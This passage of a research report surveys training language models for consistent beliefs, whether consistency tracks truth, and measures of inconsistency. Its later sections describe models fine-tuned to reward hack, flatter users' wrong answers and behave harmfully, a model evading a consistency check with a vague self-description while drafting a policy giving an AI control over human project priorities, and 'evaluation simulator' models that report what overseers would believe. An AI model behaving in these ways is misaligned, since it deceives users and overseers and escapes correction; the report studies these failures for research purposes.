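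- Negation: exactly one of "an albatross is a bird" and "an albatross is not a bird" is true.
- Implication: if an albatross is a bird, it is an animal.
- Reverse implication: if an albatross is not an animal, it is not a bird.

The last two are logically equivalent, but a model can follow one and break the other.

For each rule, the method queries the model on every statement involved and records the probability of a "yes" answer. It then calculates the probability that answers drawn independently with these probabilities would satisfy the rule. The loss to be minimized in training is the negative logarithm of that result. This loss equals the distance in the projection.

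Suppose a model assigns probability 0.9 to "a daffodil is a flower" and 0.6 to "a daffodil is mortal", and the rule is that if a daffodil is a flower, it is mortal. The rule fails only if the first statement is true and the second is false, which has probability 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. The rule therefore holds with probability 0.64, and the loss is −ln 0.64, or 0.45. Raising the second probability to 0.9 would reduce the loss to 0.09. Lowering the first to 0.1 instead would reduce it further, to 0.04, but the model would then no longer believe that a daffodil is a flower.

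To prevent this, Calanzone and colleagues also require the model to get the first statement right. The model then satisfies the rule only by answering "yes" to both statements, which has probability 0.54 and gives a loss of 0.62. Lowering the probability of "yes" to the first statement to 0.1 would now raise the loss to 2.81. Their implication training therefore both penalizes contradictions and rewards truth.

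The number of possible combinations of answers grows exponentially with the number of statements in a rule. Calanzone and colleagues convert each rule into a compact form that makes the sum fast to compute, taking about 2.5 milliseconds per rule. They also warn that treating the answers as independent can bias what the model learns. For instance, credences of 0.9 in a statement and 0.1 in its negation are coherent but still have a loss of 0.20 under the negation rule.

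The facts and rules came from *BeliefBank* (2021), whose own system used an outside solver to repair a model's answers. Calanzone and colleagues trained on facts about 7 subjects and tested on 12,636 facts about 85 others. They measured factuality with an F1 score, which is high only if a model recognises most true statements and rarely accepts false ones. Macaw, a question-answering model with 770 million parameters, initially scored 0.81 for factuality and 0.83 for following implications. An outside solver raised both scores to 0.91, while training on the rules raised them to 0.96 and 0.99.

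Ordinary training on the same limited facts used with the rules reduced factuality to 0.03. This is a weak comparison because about 90 percent of the statements were false and the model learned to call almost everything false. When both methods could use three-quarters of all the training facts, ordinary training scored 0.97 and 0.98, and training with the rules scored 0.95 and 0.98. The rules therefore helped most when labelled facts were scarce.

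Training on different rules had very different effects on Llama 2 7B, a general language model. In this table, the last three columns show how well the model's own answers fit together, with 1 as a perfect score:

| Training | Factuality | Negation | Implication | Reverse implication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Facts only | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.76 | 0.30 |
| Negation rule | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.14 | 0.68 |
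| Implication rule with known facts | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.52 |
| Both rules with known facts | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.82 |

The most factual model was also the worst at negation, giving the same verdict on a statement and its negation 99 percent of the time. Its training on implications never required it to handle negated sentences, so it may have learned to ignore the word "not". Training on both rules produced the most consistent model overall, but its factuality was 0.75 instead of 0.98.

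Calanzone and colleagues report mostly positive transfer between rules. However, training on negation made the model much less consistent under implication, and training on implication left almost no consistency under negation. Even training on forward implication barely improved consistency under reverse implication, although the two rules are logically equivalent.

The gains carried over better to new subjects. After training on six general categories, such as dogs and boats, the model answered questions about 432 narrower ones. Factuality rose from 0.21 to 0.72, implication from 0.63 to 0.80 and negation from 0.26 to 0.42, but reverse implication fell from 0.84 to 0.59. On a separate set of multi-step science arguments, models trained on implications were more consistent than the original, while training on negation alone did not help.

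### Deductive closure training

Calanzone and colleagues had to supply the rules. Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024), in *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*, had the model find them. Their method works as follows:

1. The model writes a "seed" statement, then other statements that the seed implies or contradicts.
2. It estimates the probability that each statement is true.
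3. A search finds the most probable way to label the statements true or false that respects these implications and contradictions.
4. The researchers train the model on the results.

Suppose the seed is "whales are fish", to which the model assigns a probability of 0.6. The seed implies "whales have gills", which the model gives 0.2, and contradicts "whales are mammals", which it gives 0.9. If the seed is labeled true, "whales have gills" must be true and "whales are mammals" must be false, for a combined probability of 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.012. If the seed is labeled false, the most probable labels are false for "whales have gills" and true for "whales are mammals", for a combined probability of 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.288. The method therefore labels the seed false, even though the model rated it more likely true than not.

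The correction is right in this example, but the same calculation could reject a fact because it contradicts two myths that the model rates as very likely. Akyürek and colleagues prove that a simplified version of the method improves a model's answer to a question if the related seeds are usually correct and being given a correct seed helps the model enough.

Without any labelled facts, the method raised Llama 2 7B's accuracy at checking claims from 71.7 to 83.5 percent. Leaving out the consistency step reduced this to 77.5 percent. Training only on seeds that the model already rated probable reached 80.0 percent, so much of the gain may not depend on logical relations.

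Akyürek and colleagues also used 250 pairs of similar claims, one true and one false, such as "The actress Zendaya grew up in the United States" and "The actress Zendaya grew up in Scotland." After training, the share of pairs in which the model accepted both claims fell from 34.4 to 19.2 percent. But the accuracy figures imply that the share in which it rejected both rose from 18.4 to 27.6 percent. Rejecting both is often logically consistent, since Zendaya could have grown up in a third country, but it still gets one claim wrong. Some of the reduction in contradictions may therefore have come from the model becoming more likely to reject claims.

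When seeds come from a trusted source, the researchers instead treat each one as true and train the model on what follows from it. They tested this on a known weakness of language models, which often can't name a mother's child after being trained on who the child's mother is. The model answered 2.2 percent of these reversed questions correctly after ordinary fine-tuning and 48.3 percent after deductive closure training. Accuracy in the original direction fell from 95.3 to 87.9 percent. Accuracy on reversals between people and their descriptions improved much less, to 10.7 or 15.7 percent depending on the direction. The prompt asked for implications in general, not reversals specifically, so there was some transfer, but it was uneven.

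### When a model's descriptions must match its behaviour

A model can also contradict itself by describing its behaviour wrongly. *Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) rewarded Llama 3.1 8B for agreement between its descriptions of its behaviour and the behaviour itself.

In one experiment, the model learned to imitate 100 biased coins by writing sequences of heads and tails. For 50 of them, it also learned to state the chance of heads. For the others, it saw only the flips. The researchers then took 40 of the flips-only coins and rewarded the model for stating a chance of heads that fitted the flips it produced. They used a logarithmic score, which is highest when the stated chance equals the actual share of heads. If 70 of 100 flips were heads, stating 0.7 would score −0.61 per flip, compared with −0.69 for 0.5 and −0.76 for 0.9.

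The researchers measured the fit with R², which is 1 for perfect statements, 0 for always giving the average, and negative for anything worse. R² rose from −0.23 to 0.65 on the 40 coins, and from 0.24 to 0.64 on the 10 coins held out of this training. A model trained on the right answers for the other 90 coins did no better on those 10, scoring 0.62. The statements also became more accurate about the real coins, because the model's flips already roughly followed the real biases.

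In the other experiment, the model described which requests it would refuse in categories such as hate speech, and separately responded to requests. Eight versions of a judge model, each with different ethical instructions, decided whether the responses followed the description. The researchers could then train the description to fit the behaviour or the behaviour to fit the description.

Training the descriptions made them much better predictors of behaviour. When another model used a description to write requests that should be refused, Llama refused 36 percent of them before training and 92 percent after. Training the behaviour instead of the descriptions reduced the success rate of harmful requests on a standard test from 15 to 0.5 percent, but raised refusals of harmless requests from 1 to 10 percent. Consistency also rose for categories and principles left out of the training. These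 cases still only compare descriptions with behaviour, so they don't show whether the model became more consistent in other ways, such as between a statement and its negation.

### Penalties for incoherent credences

*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes a penalty on credences equal to the largest profit per dollar staked that a bookmaker could guarantee, the same quantity Andrews and Sarkar measured in their stock forecasts. In the museum example, the credences of 0.8 and 0.3 add up to 1.1, so the penalty would be 0.05. Credences of 0.9 and 0.1 would have no penalty, so the penalty doesn't push a model towards certainty. It can be calculated without knowing the right answers, but for the same reason it doesn't penalize credences that are coherent but wrong. Andrews therefore recommends using it alongside other training signals.

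In theory, such a penalty doesn't have to reduce accuracy. Dragonevskiy extends the theorem of Predd and colleagues to show that moving incoherent credences to the nearest ones that obey the rules improves the Brier score whatever happens, even when the penalty enforces only some of the rules. The lottery example shows that this isn't true for yes-or-no beliefs.

Dragonevskiy also trained language models with a Dutch-book penalty, which reduced the guaranteed profit from violations of the negation rule about a hundredfold. The version that worked reliably also had a calibration term, which helps tie the model's probabilities to facts. That term alone reduced the profit only by a factor of about 2.4, so training for accuracy made the model more coherent, but the penalty had a much larger effect. The gains carried over to a new wording of negation and to a more complex pattern that the training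 hadn't used.

Low incoherence was less impressive in a model with 7 billion parameters because the model had near-total confidence on most questions, and such extreme probabilities leave little room for measured incoherence. The training also did nothing to stop the model from making up facts.

### Cheap ways to avoid contradictions

A model can satisfy a contradiction penalty without learning anything. Suppose it believes both that Canberra is the capital of Australia and that Sydney is. The table uses the lottery's scoring, with a penalty of 5 for a contradiction:

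| Beliefs | Penalty alone | Truth reward alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra and Sydney | −5 | −8 | −13 |
| Sydney only | 0 | −9 | −9 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Canberra only | 0 | 1 | 1 |

With the penalty alone, changing the true belief to fit the false one scores the same as doing the reverse. Adding the truth reward makes Canberra the best answer. However, the combined score also rises from −13 to −9 if the model drops the true belief and keeps the false one, so training could make this mistake before reaching the best answer. If the truth reward doesn't cover the question, only the penalty applies, as in the first column. Training on wrong labels would be even worse, because the truth reward and the penalty would then both favor settling on the false belief.

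A model can also avoid the penalty by suspending judgement. An empty belief set is consistent, but it scores 0 in the lottery, compared with 10.5 for the best consistent set. A truth reward prevents this as long as it gives points for right answers. If it only subtracts points for wrong ones, a model that believes nothing gets the best possible score.

A system that reports credences can avoid a penalty on contradictions by giving every question the same uninformative probability. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) describes a probe trained so that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1. Giving 0.5 to everything satisfies that rule, so the training loss includes a second term that rewards confidence. Together, the two terms rule out 0.5, but they can't distinguish truth from falsehood, because swapping the two probabilities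 leaves the loss unchanged.

When Dragonevskiy trained with the Dutch-book penalty alone, half of the runs collapsed into uninformative probabilities. Adding the calibration term fixed this without reducing accuracy. A proper scoring rule prevents the collapse because it rewards a model for using the information it has, but this works only on questions that the score covers.

Vague answers are harder to prevent, because they are usually true. "The museum opens on some days" is unlikely to contradict anything, and if every true statement earns the same reward, a model has no reason to be more specific. In early versions of Self-CTRL, models often described their behaviour with the principle "be safe", whatever the request. A model that refused every request and said so would also have been consistent. Pres and colleagues asked for specific criteria, used judges with conflicting ethical views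 so that they would disagree over a vague rule, and penalised refusals that the stated rule didn't require.

These measures didn't stop every evasion. One request was for a company policy that gave an AI assistant final control over which projects to prioritise. After training on descriptions, the model still wrote the policy, but its rule for requests about human control over AI now prohibited only unrelated harms, such as hacking credit card systems. The judges had instructions to reject irrelevant rules, but they gave this one a perfect score for consistency. A second model, Qwen3-8B, complied with almost every training request, so a vague rule and a precise one fitted its behaviour equally well. The coin experiment avoided the problem because the model had to state a number, which the flips could show to be wrong.

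## Does making beliefs more consistent make them truer?

Removing a contradiction makes a model's beliefs truer only if the model keeps the true belief, and consistency alone can't ensure that. Agreement is good evidence of truth when it comes from independent sources, but one model's answers all come from the same training. In experiments, training models to give consistent answers made some faults rarer and others more common. Methods that use only consistency to identify truth often identify something other than truth.

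### When agreement is evidence

Suppose a claim has a probability of 0.1 before anyone speaks, and a witness would assert it with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false. By Bayes' theorem, the witness's assertion raises the claim's probability to 0.08/(0.08 + 0.18), or about 0.31. If a second, equally reliable witness independently asserts it too, the probability rises to 0.064/(0.064 + 0.036), or 0.64. A third would raise it to about 0.88.

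The 0.64 figure assumes what *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?* calls conditional independence, which means that once we know whether the claim is true, one witness's assertion doesn't change the chance that the other will assert it. A second witness who just repeats the first adds no evidence, so the probability stays at 0.31. If the second witness copies half the time and otherwise reports independently, the probability rises only to 0.40.

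A witness who would assert a claim equally often whether it is true or false provides no evidence for it, and two such witnesses usually provide none together, even if they are independent. *Reconciling probability theory and coherentism* (2014) argues that there is an exception when they agree on incidental details. Suppose two people would each tell a story about a thief with an umbrella, whether or not there was a thief. If there was one, both name the umbrella's real colour, which is equally likely to be any of ten. If there wasn't, each independently picks one of the ten colours at random. One person saying "red" is no evidence of a thief, but if both say "red", the odds that there was one rise tenfold.

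If witnesses settle on a story beforehand, their agreement does not affect how likely the story is to be true, as Olsson points out in *The Impossibility of Coherence* (2005). Penalizing a model for contradictions during training has a similar effect. Before this training, agreement between two of the model's answers may be a sign that it knows the subject. Afterwards, agreement is weaker evidence because the penalty may be the only reason the answers agree.

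### Why better fit doesn't always mean more truth

Some consistent sets of statements fit together better than others. "John was at the crime scene", "John has a gun" and "John had a motive" support one another, while three unrelated facts do not. Epistemologists call this coherence, but this report calls it fit, because "coherence" can also mean that credences obey the probability axioms. One proposed measure of fit divides the probability that all the statements are true by the product of their separate probabilities. Two unrelated statements score 1. Two statements that each have a probability of 0.1 but are always true together score 0.1/0.01, or 10.

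One might hope that, other things being equal, a set with better fit is always more likely to be true. Bovens and Hartmann (2006), in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, show that no measure of fit can guarantee this. They compare two sets of three statements, each reported by three independent sources. Before the reports, both sets have the same probability of being entirely true:

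| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| All three true | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Exactly one false | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Exactly two false | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| All three false | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| All true, given reports from strong sources | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| All true, given reports from weak sources | 0.17 | 0.15 |

A strong source here is a tenth as likely to assert a statement when it is false as when it is true, and a weak source is half as likely. With strong sources, several false reports together are very improbable, so the main danger is a single false statement, and that danger is greater for set A. With weak sources, two false reports together are more probable, and that danger is greater for set B.

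Fit depends only on the statements, so a measure of fit must rank sets A and B the same way whatever the quality of the sources. A measure that ranks A higher therefore favors the set less likely to be true when the sources are strong, and one that ranks B higher does so when they are weak. Bovens and Hartmann prefer to accept that some sets can't be ranked against each other by fit. Olsson notes that a measure could also avoid the problem in their example by scoring the two sets equally.

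Olsson's own result uses a simpler case, in which two witnesses name the same suspect. Each witness either knows the culprit or picks a suspect at random, and we don't know which. Suppose each has a 50 percent chance of knowing. If there are ten equally likely suspects, the one they both name is guilty with probability 0.93, compared with 0.89 if there are three. Agreement on one of ten is more striking, so it counts for more. But if each witness has only a 5 percent chance of knowing, the probability is 0.21 with ten suspects and 0.40 with three. It is lower with ten because both witnesses are probably guessing, and each suspect was less likely to be guilty beforehand.

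So no measure of fit can rank the two cases correctly for every level of reliability. Olsson proves that, in cases like this, the only measures guaranteed never to rank cases wrongly are those that give every case the same score, which makes them useless for comparing cases.

These results show that the value of coherence as evidence of truth depends on how reliable the sources are, not that coherence is never evidence of truth. Herzberg (2014), in *A graded Bayesian coherence notion*, objects that this literature treats a person's beliefs as independent witness reports. Herzberg instead represents a belief system as a set of conditional degrees of belief and argues that the usual measures of coherence don't apply to it, so the results don't refute the view that coherence justifies beliefs. Even so, inferring truth from a model's consistency requires knowing something about the model's reliability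 on the subject, and someone who already knows a lot about that has less need of the inference.

### One model is not many witnesses

A model's answers to different wordings of a question are more like copies of one report than like independent reports. Suppose ten independent witnesses, each right 80 percent of the time, all give the same answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers were equally likely at the start. The odds that they are right are 4 to the tenth power, or about a million to one. But suppose a model has learned the right answer to 80 percent of such questions and a popular myth about the other 20 percent, and always repeats what it has learned. Its answers to ten wordings of a question will always agree, but they will be right only 80 percent of the time.

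Asking a model the same question several times and taking its most common answer helps with random errors. If the model usually gets a calculation right but makes a different mistake each time it goes wrong, the most common answer will probably be correct. This doesn't help when the model keeps making the same error, as with systematic falsehoods in training text, which models learn roughly as easily as the truth. Training a model to match its own most common answer would remove the random errors but reinforce these falsehoods.

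### Training faulty models to agree with themselves

The largest experiment on this question is by Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*. They took seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and fine-tuned them to have one of four known faults:

- **Emergent misalignment.** Training on a narrow kind of bad answer, such as risky financial advice, makes the model harmful on other subjects too.
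- **Reward hacking.** The model exploits flaws in how a task is graded, for example by hard-coding the answers to a test.
- **Sycophancy.** The model confirms a user's wrong answer, such as that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 8. (It is 6.)
- **Spurious correlation.** The model judges restaurant reviews by an irrelevant cue, such as whether they mention "ambiance".

They then trained these models further with one of seven methods and measured whether the fault became more or less common:

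- **Self-confidence** samples three answers and trains on the one to which the model gives the highest average probability per token.
- **Diverse decoding** generates answers with three different sampling procedures and trains on the one that a separate small model ranks highest.
- **Multi-view consistency** asks for a plain answer, one with step-by-step reasoning and one in a structured format. It keeps the plain answer only if at least one of the others agrees with it.
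- **Self-refinement** has the model draft an answer and trains on its revision.
- **Self-rewarding** has the model score its own answer and trains on the answer and score together.
- **Bias-augmented consistency training** takes the model's answer to a neutral prompt and trains it to give the same answer when the prompt contains a misleading cue.
- **Activation consistency training** also pairs a neutral prompt with a misleading one, but makes the model's internal activations match instead of its answers.

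The seven methods vary a lot in how much they involve consistency. Self-refinement, for instance, never checks whether two answers agree, and none of the seven checks for logical contradictions between beliefs.

Across 602 runs, the effect depended mainly on the fault. The table shows how often the fault became less common, then the average change in percentage points for the two methods that pair neutral and misleading prompts:

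| Fault | Runs in which it fell | Activation consistency | Bias-augmented consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Reward hacking | 63% | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| Spurious correlation | 50% | +9.5 | −13.2 |
| Sycophancy | 25% | +18.8 | +10.0 |

Sycophancy is the fault most directly related to truth, because the model endorses false arithmetic. It usually got worse. The self-confidence method reduced it in only 15 percent of runs.

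Africa and Mani's explanation is that consistency training strengthens behaviour that is already stable and weakens behaviour that isn't. Sycophantic answers followed a rigid template of validation and praise, while reward hacking took many forms. When two models of different sizes wrote training answers to the same prompts, their answers differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. This result fits the explanation, but it covers only two faults and measures variation between models, not how much one model's behaviour varies with the wording of a prompt.

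Some of the benefit did not come from consistency. As a control, Africa and Mani trained four of the models on their own answers without scoring, comparing or selecting them. Each model generated one answer per prompt by taking the most probable next token at every step. This "greedy self-training" reduced reward hacking in 70 percent of runs and emergent misalignment in 80 percent, about as often as the consistency methods did. On average, reward hacking fell by 7.1 percentage points and emergent misalignment by 0.8. Sycophancy fell by only 0.7 points, whereas the self-confidence method raised it by 4.2 points and self-refinement by 7.8.

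The control suggests that a model loses some faults just by training on its own text, and that selecting or revising answers is what makes sycophancy worse. Selection can have a large effect. If 60 percent of a model's answers are sycophantic, the highest-scoring of three will be sycophantic 94 percent of the time if sycophantic answers always score higher than honest ones, and 22 percent of the time if they always score lower. But in most of the cases that Africa and Mani checked, an answer's score was only weakly related to whether it showed the fault. In a test on reward hacking, choosing among up to 16 answers worked no better than using a single answer. The rise in sycophancy is therefore only partly explained. Choosing answers with an outside reward model, which doesn't measure self-agreement, also made sycophancy worse, so the cause may not be specific to consistency.

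The result for sycophancy also depends heavily on the starting model. In Llama models that had not gone through instruction tuning, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, consistency training raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 percentage points. In the instruction-tuned versions, the average change was −0.2 points. Most people use instruction-tuned models, so the headline figure overstates the danger for them. Earlier work had found that training on paired prompts reduces sycophancy in ordinary models. Africa and Mani attribute the difference to how the models answer the neutral prompts. An ordinary model usually answers these honestly, so training it to copy those answers makes it more honest, whereas their faulty models were often sycophantic even on the neutral prompts.

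All four faults were artificial, and faults that arise in normal training may be more or less stable. Other language models did much of the grading. The researchers ran the largest models only once per condition, and in those runs the pattern partly reversed, with reward hacking becoming more common. Consistency training also changed other behaviour, though the exact cause is uncertain. On a standard test of compliance with harmful requests, the average score rose from 0.003 to 0.113 after training, with increases in 489 of 494 runs.

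### Searching for truth with consistency alone

If consistency were a reliable sign of truth, researchers could use it to find out what a model knows without having any right answers. Contrast-consistent search, introduced in 2022 in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, was an influential attempt. It appends "yes" and then "no" to the same question, records the model's internal activations each time, and trains a probe to turn them into two probabilities, p and q. The loss to minimise is

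(1 − p − q)² + min(p, q)².

The first part of the loss enforces the negation rule. The second part stops the probe from giving 0.5 to everything, but it also pushes the probe towards certainty. The loss is 0.25 for probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, 0.16 for 0.6 and 0.4, and only 0.0001 for 0.99 and 0.01. Because of this push, the probe's outputs aren't the model's credences.

On ten varied sets of questions, the method did better than simply asking the model. But truth isn't the only feature that reverses when "yes" becomes "no". If the prompt mentions that Alice thinks the answer is yes, then "Alice agrees with this" is true of one version and false of the other, so a probe that tracks Alice's opinion can have a perfect loss. Farquhar and colleagues showed in 2023 that this happens in practice.

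*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) introduced a more ambitious method, internal coherence maximisation. It looks for a set of true-or-false labels that are logically consistent and also "mutually predictable", meaning that the model can predict each label from the others. The version for large datasets works roughly as follows:

1. The model labels every statement, and the procedure repairs any logical conflicts by choosing the most probable consistent labels.
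2. It divides the statements into groups, keeping logically related ones together.
3. For each group, it trains the model on the labels of all the other groups, has that model relabel the group, and repairs any new conflicts.
4. It combines the new labels, trains the model on them, and repeats the process.

On several datasets, training on these labels gave about the same accuracy as training on the correct ones. This is impressive, but the logical part of the method may not contribute much to it. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues compared the method with simpler ones. One of these, bootstrapping, repeatedly shows the model its own earlier labels as examples and asks it to label again. It produced labels of similar accuracy using much less compute, with no separate step for repairing contradictions.

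Mutual predictability has the same weakness as contrast-consistent search, because a model could predict labels from one another if they all recorded what a conservative would say. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters using contrast-consistent search, bootstrapping and several related methods on Llama 3.1 models. In one test, the methods had to tell correct solutions to maths problems from incorrect ones. Adding a character who agreed with one solution, chosen at random, lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Adding punctuation to one solution usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its tense usually changed it by less than 2.

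The methods failed more clearly on political statements. Each statement had one label for whether it was factually correct and another for its political leaning, and the two were unrelated. Even with a prompt about factual correctness, almost every method gave labels that matched political leaning better than correctness. The exception was a method that combined many candidate directions in the model's activations. These methods seem to find whichever feature is most prominent in the model, which isn't always truth.

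The methods also had trouble when nearly all the training examples were of one kind. Canavan and colleagues tested whether they could rank safe sequences of computer commands above malicious ones after training on sets that were 99 or 100 percent safe. None of the methods that learned from these sets ranked a random safe sequence above a random malicious one more than 75 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A probe trained instead on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger reached 87 percent with the larger Llama model, but 67 percent with the smaller one.

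The methods also failed to separate questions with a factual answer from those without one. When the data mixed maths solutions with political value judgements, the methods assigned about as much confidence to the value judgements as to the maths. Combining consistency with labelled easy questions helped in some tests but solved none of the three problems reliably.

Some of the tests were unrealistic, and Canavan and colleagues didn't try richer consistency rules, such as those for conjunctions, which might exclude more of the false candidates. But the tests also gave contrast-consistent search an advantage. The method doesn't determine which end of its scale means "true", so the researchers used the correct answers to choose the better direction. Those answers wouldn't be available in real use, so people might not notice if the method had found political leaning instead of truth.

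### Stable answers and accurate ones

Even a correct belief that a model states every time it is asked may be fragile. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) selected 995 questions that a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters answered correctly 30 times out of 30. When they added misleading context, its accuracy fell from 100 to 33.8 percent. For example, it always named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, until other "agents" in the conversation agreed on Jacob Palis.

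Xu and colleagues propose judging a model's belief partly by how well the model answers related questions. For each of 2,000 facts, they collected about eight such questions. For a fact about Viana, for example, they might include what else he did in his career. Their score multiplies how often the model gets the main question right by the geometric mean of how often it gets the related ones right. If it always gets the main question right and gets three related ones right 90, 90 and 40 percent of the time, the score is about 0.69.

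This score predicted which beliefs would survive. Among facts that a model always got right at first, a single misleading exchange between other agents lowered accuracy as follows:

| Model | Drop for the lowest-scoring 35% | Drop for the highest-scoring 35% |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 25.7% | 16.0% |
| Qwen3 30B | 28.8% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning version | 22.6% | 11.3% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 28.3% | 18.7% |

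Xu and colleagues call the measure "neighbor-consistency", but it counts correct answers to related questions, so calculating it requires knowing those answers. A model with a consistent set of false beliefs about Viana would score zero. The study is therefore good evidence that knowing a subject well protects a true belief, but not that consistent beliefs are more likely to be true.

The researchers also trained a model on 100 facts it hadn't known, teaching it to give the same answer whether or not the prompt contained other material. Under misleading pressure, it was right 60.6 percent of the time, compared with 33.4 percent for a model given the best ordinary training. Consistency training made the model's beliefs more accurate under pressure because the researchers had chosen true answers to keep stable. They acknowledge that the same method could make a false belief resistant to correction.

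*Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, examines more directly whether consistency comes with other good habits of thought. It lists seven ways of failing to seek the truth, including parroting common wisdom, avoiding claims that might offend and holding inconsistent beliefs. It measures consistency by how well a separate model can predict an answer from the answers to other questions. Models that scored well on this measure also tended to rank high on LMArena, a leaderboard based on people's votes between pairs of answers. But people can prefer an answer for reasons other than its truth, so this result only weakly supports using consistency as a stand-in for accuracy.

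The training results are more informative. About half the time, training on one measure had no effect on another or made it worse. But training for consistency on conceptual questions made models better at clearing up conceptual confusion, as judged by another model. In forecasting, training on the Brier score, a measure of accuracy, made forecasts both more accurate and more consistent, while training on other measures did not improve accuracy. The author considers these findings preliminary, but they fit the suspicion that making beliefs truer is more likely to make them somewhat more consistent than the reverse.

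One study found that a measure of coherence over time was related to accuracy. If you expect thinking about a question to raise your credence, you should raise it now, so a coherent reasoner's changes of mind shouldn't be predictable. The study tested whether a model's starting credence predicts which way its reasoning will move it. Models whose reasoning tended to reinforce their starting view did worse at forecasting events and predicting academic reviews. This is a correlation across models, so it doesn't show that training away the pattern would improve their forecasts.

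### When nobody can check the answer

Consistency would be most valuable on questions that people can't answer, because developers can't reward a system for getting those right. "Eliciting latent knowledge" is researchers' name for the general problem of training a system to report what it believes about things its developers can't observe. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that feedback on a system's answers can't guarantee that it will learn to do this.

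Suppose an engineer trains a model to judge whether code is correct. The engineer rewards answers that match their own judgement, which is right about all the training code. An honest model reports its own best guess about the code, while an "evaluation simulator" reports what the engineer would conclude. If both models are capable enough, they give the same answers throughout training and earn the same reward. Their answers differ only later, on code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to notice. Training that selects only for performance may therefore produce the simulator.

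Mistakes by the engineer make things worse. If the engineer regularly approves code with a certain kind of bug, a model can learn the pattern, and the honest model loses reward whenever it points out the bug. Friedl and colleagues prove that every fully capable model will then be a simulator. Unpredictable mistakes are less harmful because a model can't learn to imitate them.

The proofs rest on the strong assumptions that the model responds optimally to any change in its environment, that it describes the world in the same terms as its developers, and that each question is about the value of one variable. The theorem about the engineer's regular mistakes also assumes that the model's answers don't affect the things it is asked about. The result for perfect feedback shows that training may produce a simulator, but not how likely that is. Real training methods could favour the honest model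 for other reasons, for instance if honesty is easier to learn, and developers could also use evidence from inside the model.

A contradiction penalty may not separate the two models. An engineer who misses a bug will believe that the code is correct, that it has no bugs and that it is safe to release. A model that simulates this engineer will give three consistent answers, all of which may be false. The penalty would help if the engineer's judgements on difficult code contradicted one another, because a model that imitated them would contradict itself too.

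## How can contradictory sets of yes-or-no beliefs be ranked?

A penalty based only on whether beliefs conflict is the same for one contradiction as for a thousand. Computer scientists have proposed many finer measures, but these often give different rankings, and none of them takes into account whether the beliefs are true. Rewarding truth and penalising inconsistency together requires choosing how much weight to give a contradiction relative to a false belief, and that choice can reverse the ranking. A few comparisons are the same whatever the weight, and one of the measures can be used to identify which inconsistent sets could ever be the best choice when truth is rewarded.

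Suppose a museum opens on Mondays (p), has a café (q) and is free to enter (r). All three statements are true. Three visitors have these belief sets:

- X = {p, q, r, not-r}. It opens on Mondays, it has a café, it is free, and it isn't free.
- Y = {p, q, not-(p and q)}. It opens on Mondays, it has a café, and it doesn't do both.
- Z = {not-p, not-q, r}. It is closed on Mondays, it has no café, and it is free.

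X and Y are inconsistent, but each contains only one false belief. Z is consistent, and two of its three beliefs are false.

### Four measures of inconsistency

*Inconsistency Measures for Relational Databases* (Parisi and Grant, 2019) defines ten measures, four of which cover the main ideas. Below, "conflict" means a minimal inconsistent subset.

- Count the conflicts.
- Count the conflicts, but give each one a weight of 1 divided by its number of beliefs. A conflict between two beliefs then adds 1/2, and one among ten adds 1/10.
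- Find the fewest beliefs that someone would have to delete to make the set consistent.
- Find the highest probability that all the beliefs could have at once. This is Knight's measure, after the logician Kevin Knight. A consistent set reaches 1, and lower values mean more inconsistency.

In X, the probabilities of r and not-r add up to 1, so they can't both be above 1/2. In Y, at least one of the three beliefs is false in any situation, so their probabilities add up to at most 2 and can't all be above 2/3. They can all equal 2/3 if the museum is equally likely to have both features, only the Monday opening, or only the café, because each belief is true in two of those three situations. Rafiee Rad (2022), in *Probabilistic Entailment on First Order Languages and Reasoning with Inconsistencies*, proves that some assignment of probabilities always attains the highest value, so Knight's measure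 is well defined for any finite set.

The table adds three sets: the 21 beliefs about the 20-ticket lottery, two contradictions on separate subjects, and a model's answers to 20 wordings of one question, where ten answers amount to "yes" and ten to "no".

| Set | Conflicts | Weighted by size | Fewest deletions | Knight's measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Y | 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 2/3 |
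| Z | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Lottery | 1 | 1/21 | 1 | 20/21 |
| Two separate contradictions | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1/2 |
| Twenty wordings | 100 | 50 | 10 | 1/2 |

The last row shows how the count can mislead anyone who tests language models. The model is divided over a single fact, but the count reaches 100 because each "yes" conflicts with each "no". If the researcher doubled the number of wordings and the answers split evenly again, the count would rise to 400, while Knight's measure would stay at 1/2.

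Knight's measure has the opposite weakness. It depends only on the worst conflict in a set, not on the number of conflicts. Both lists about a shop from the first section have a value of 1/2, although one contains one contradictory pair and the other contains two. Thimm judged the list with two pairs more inconsistent, and it is also more inconsistent by the other three measures.

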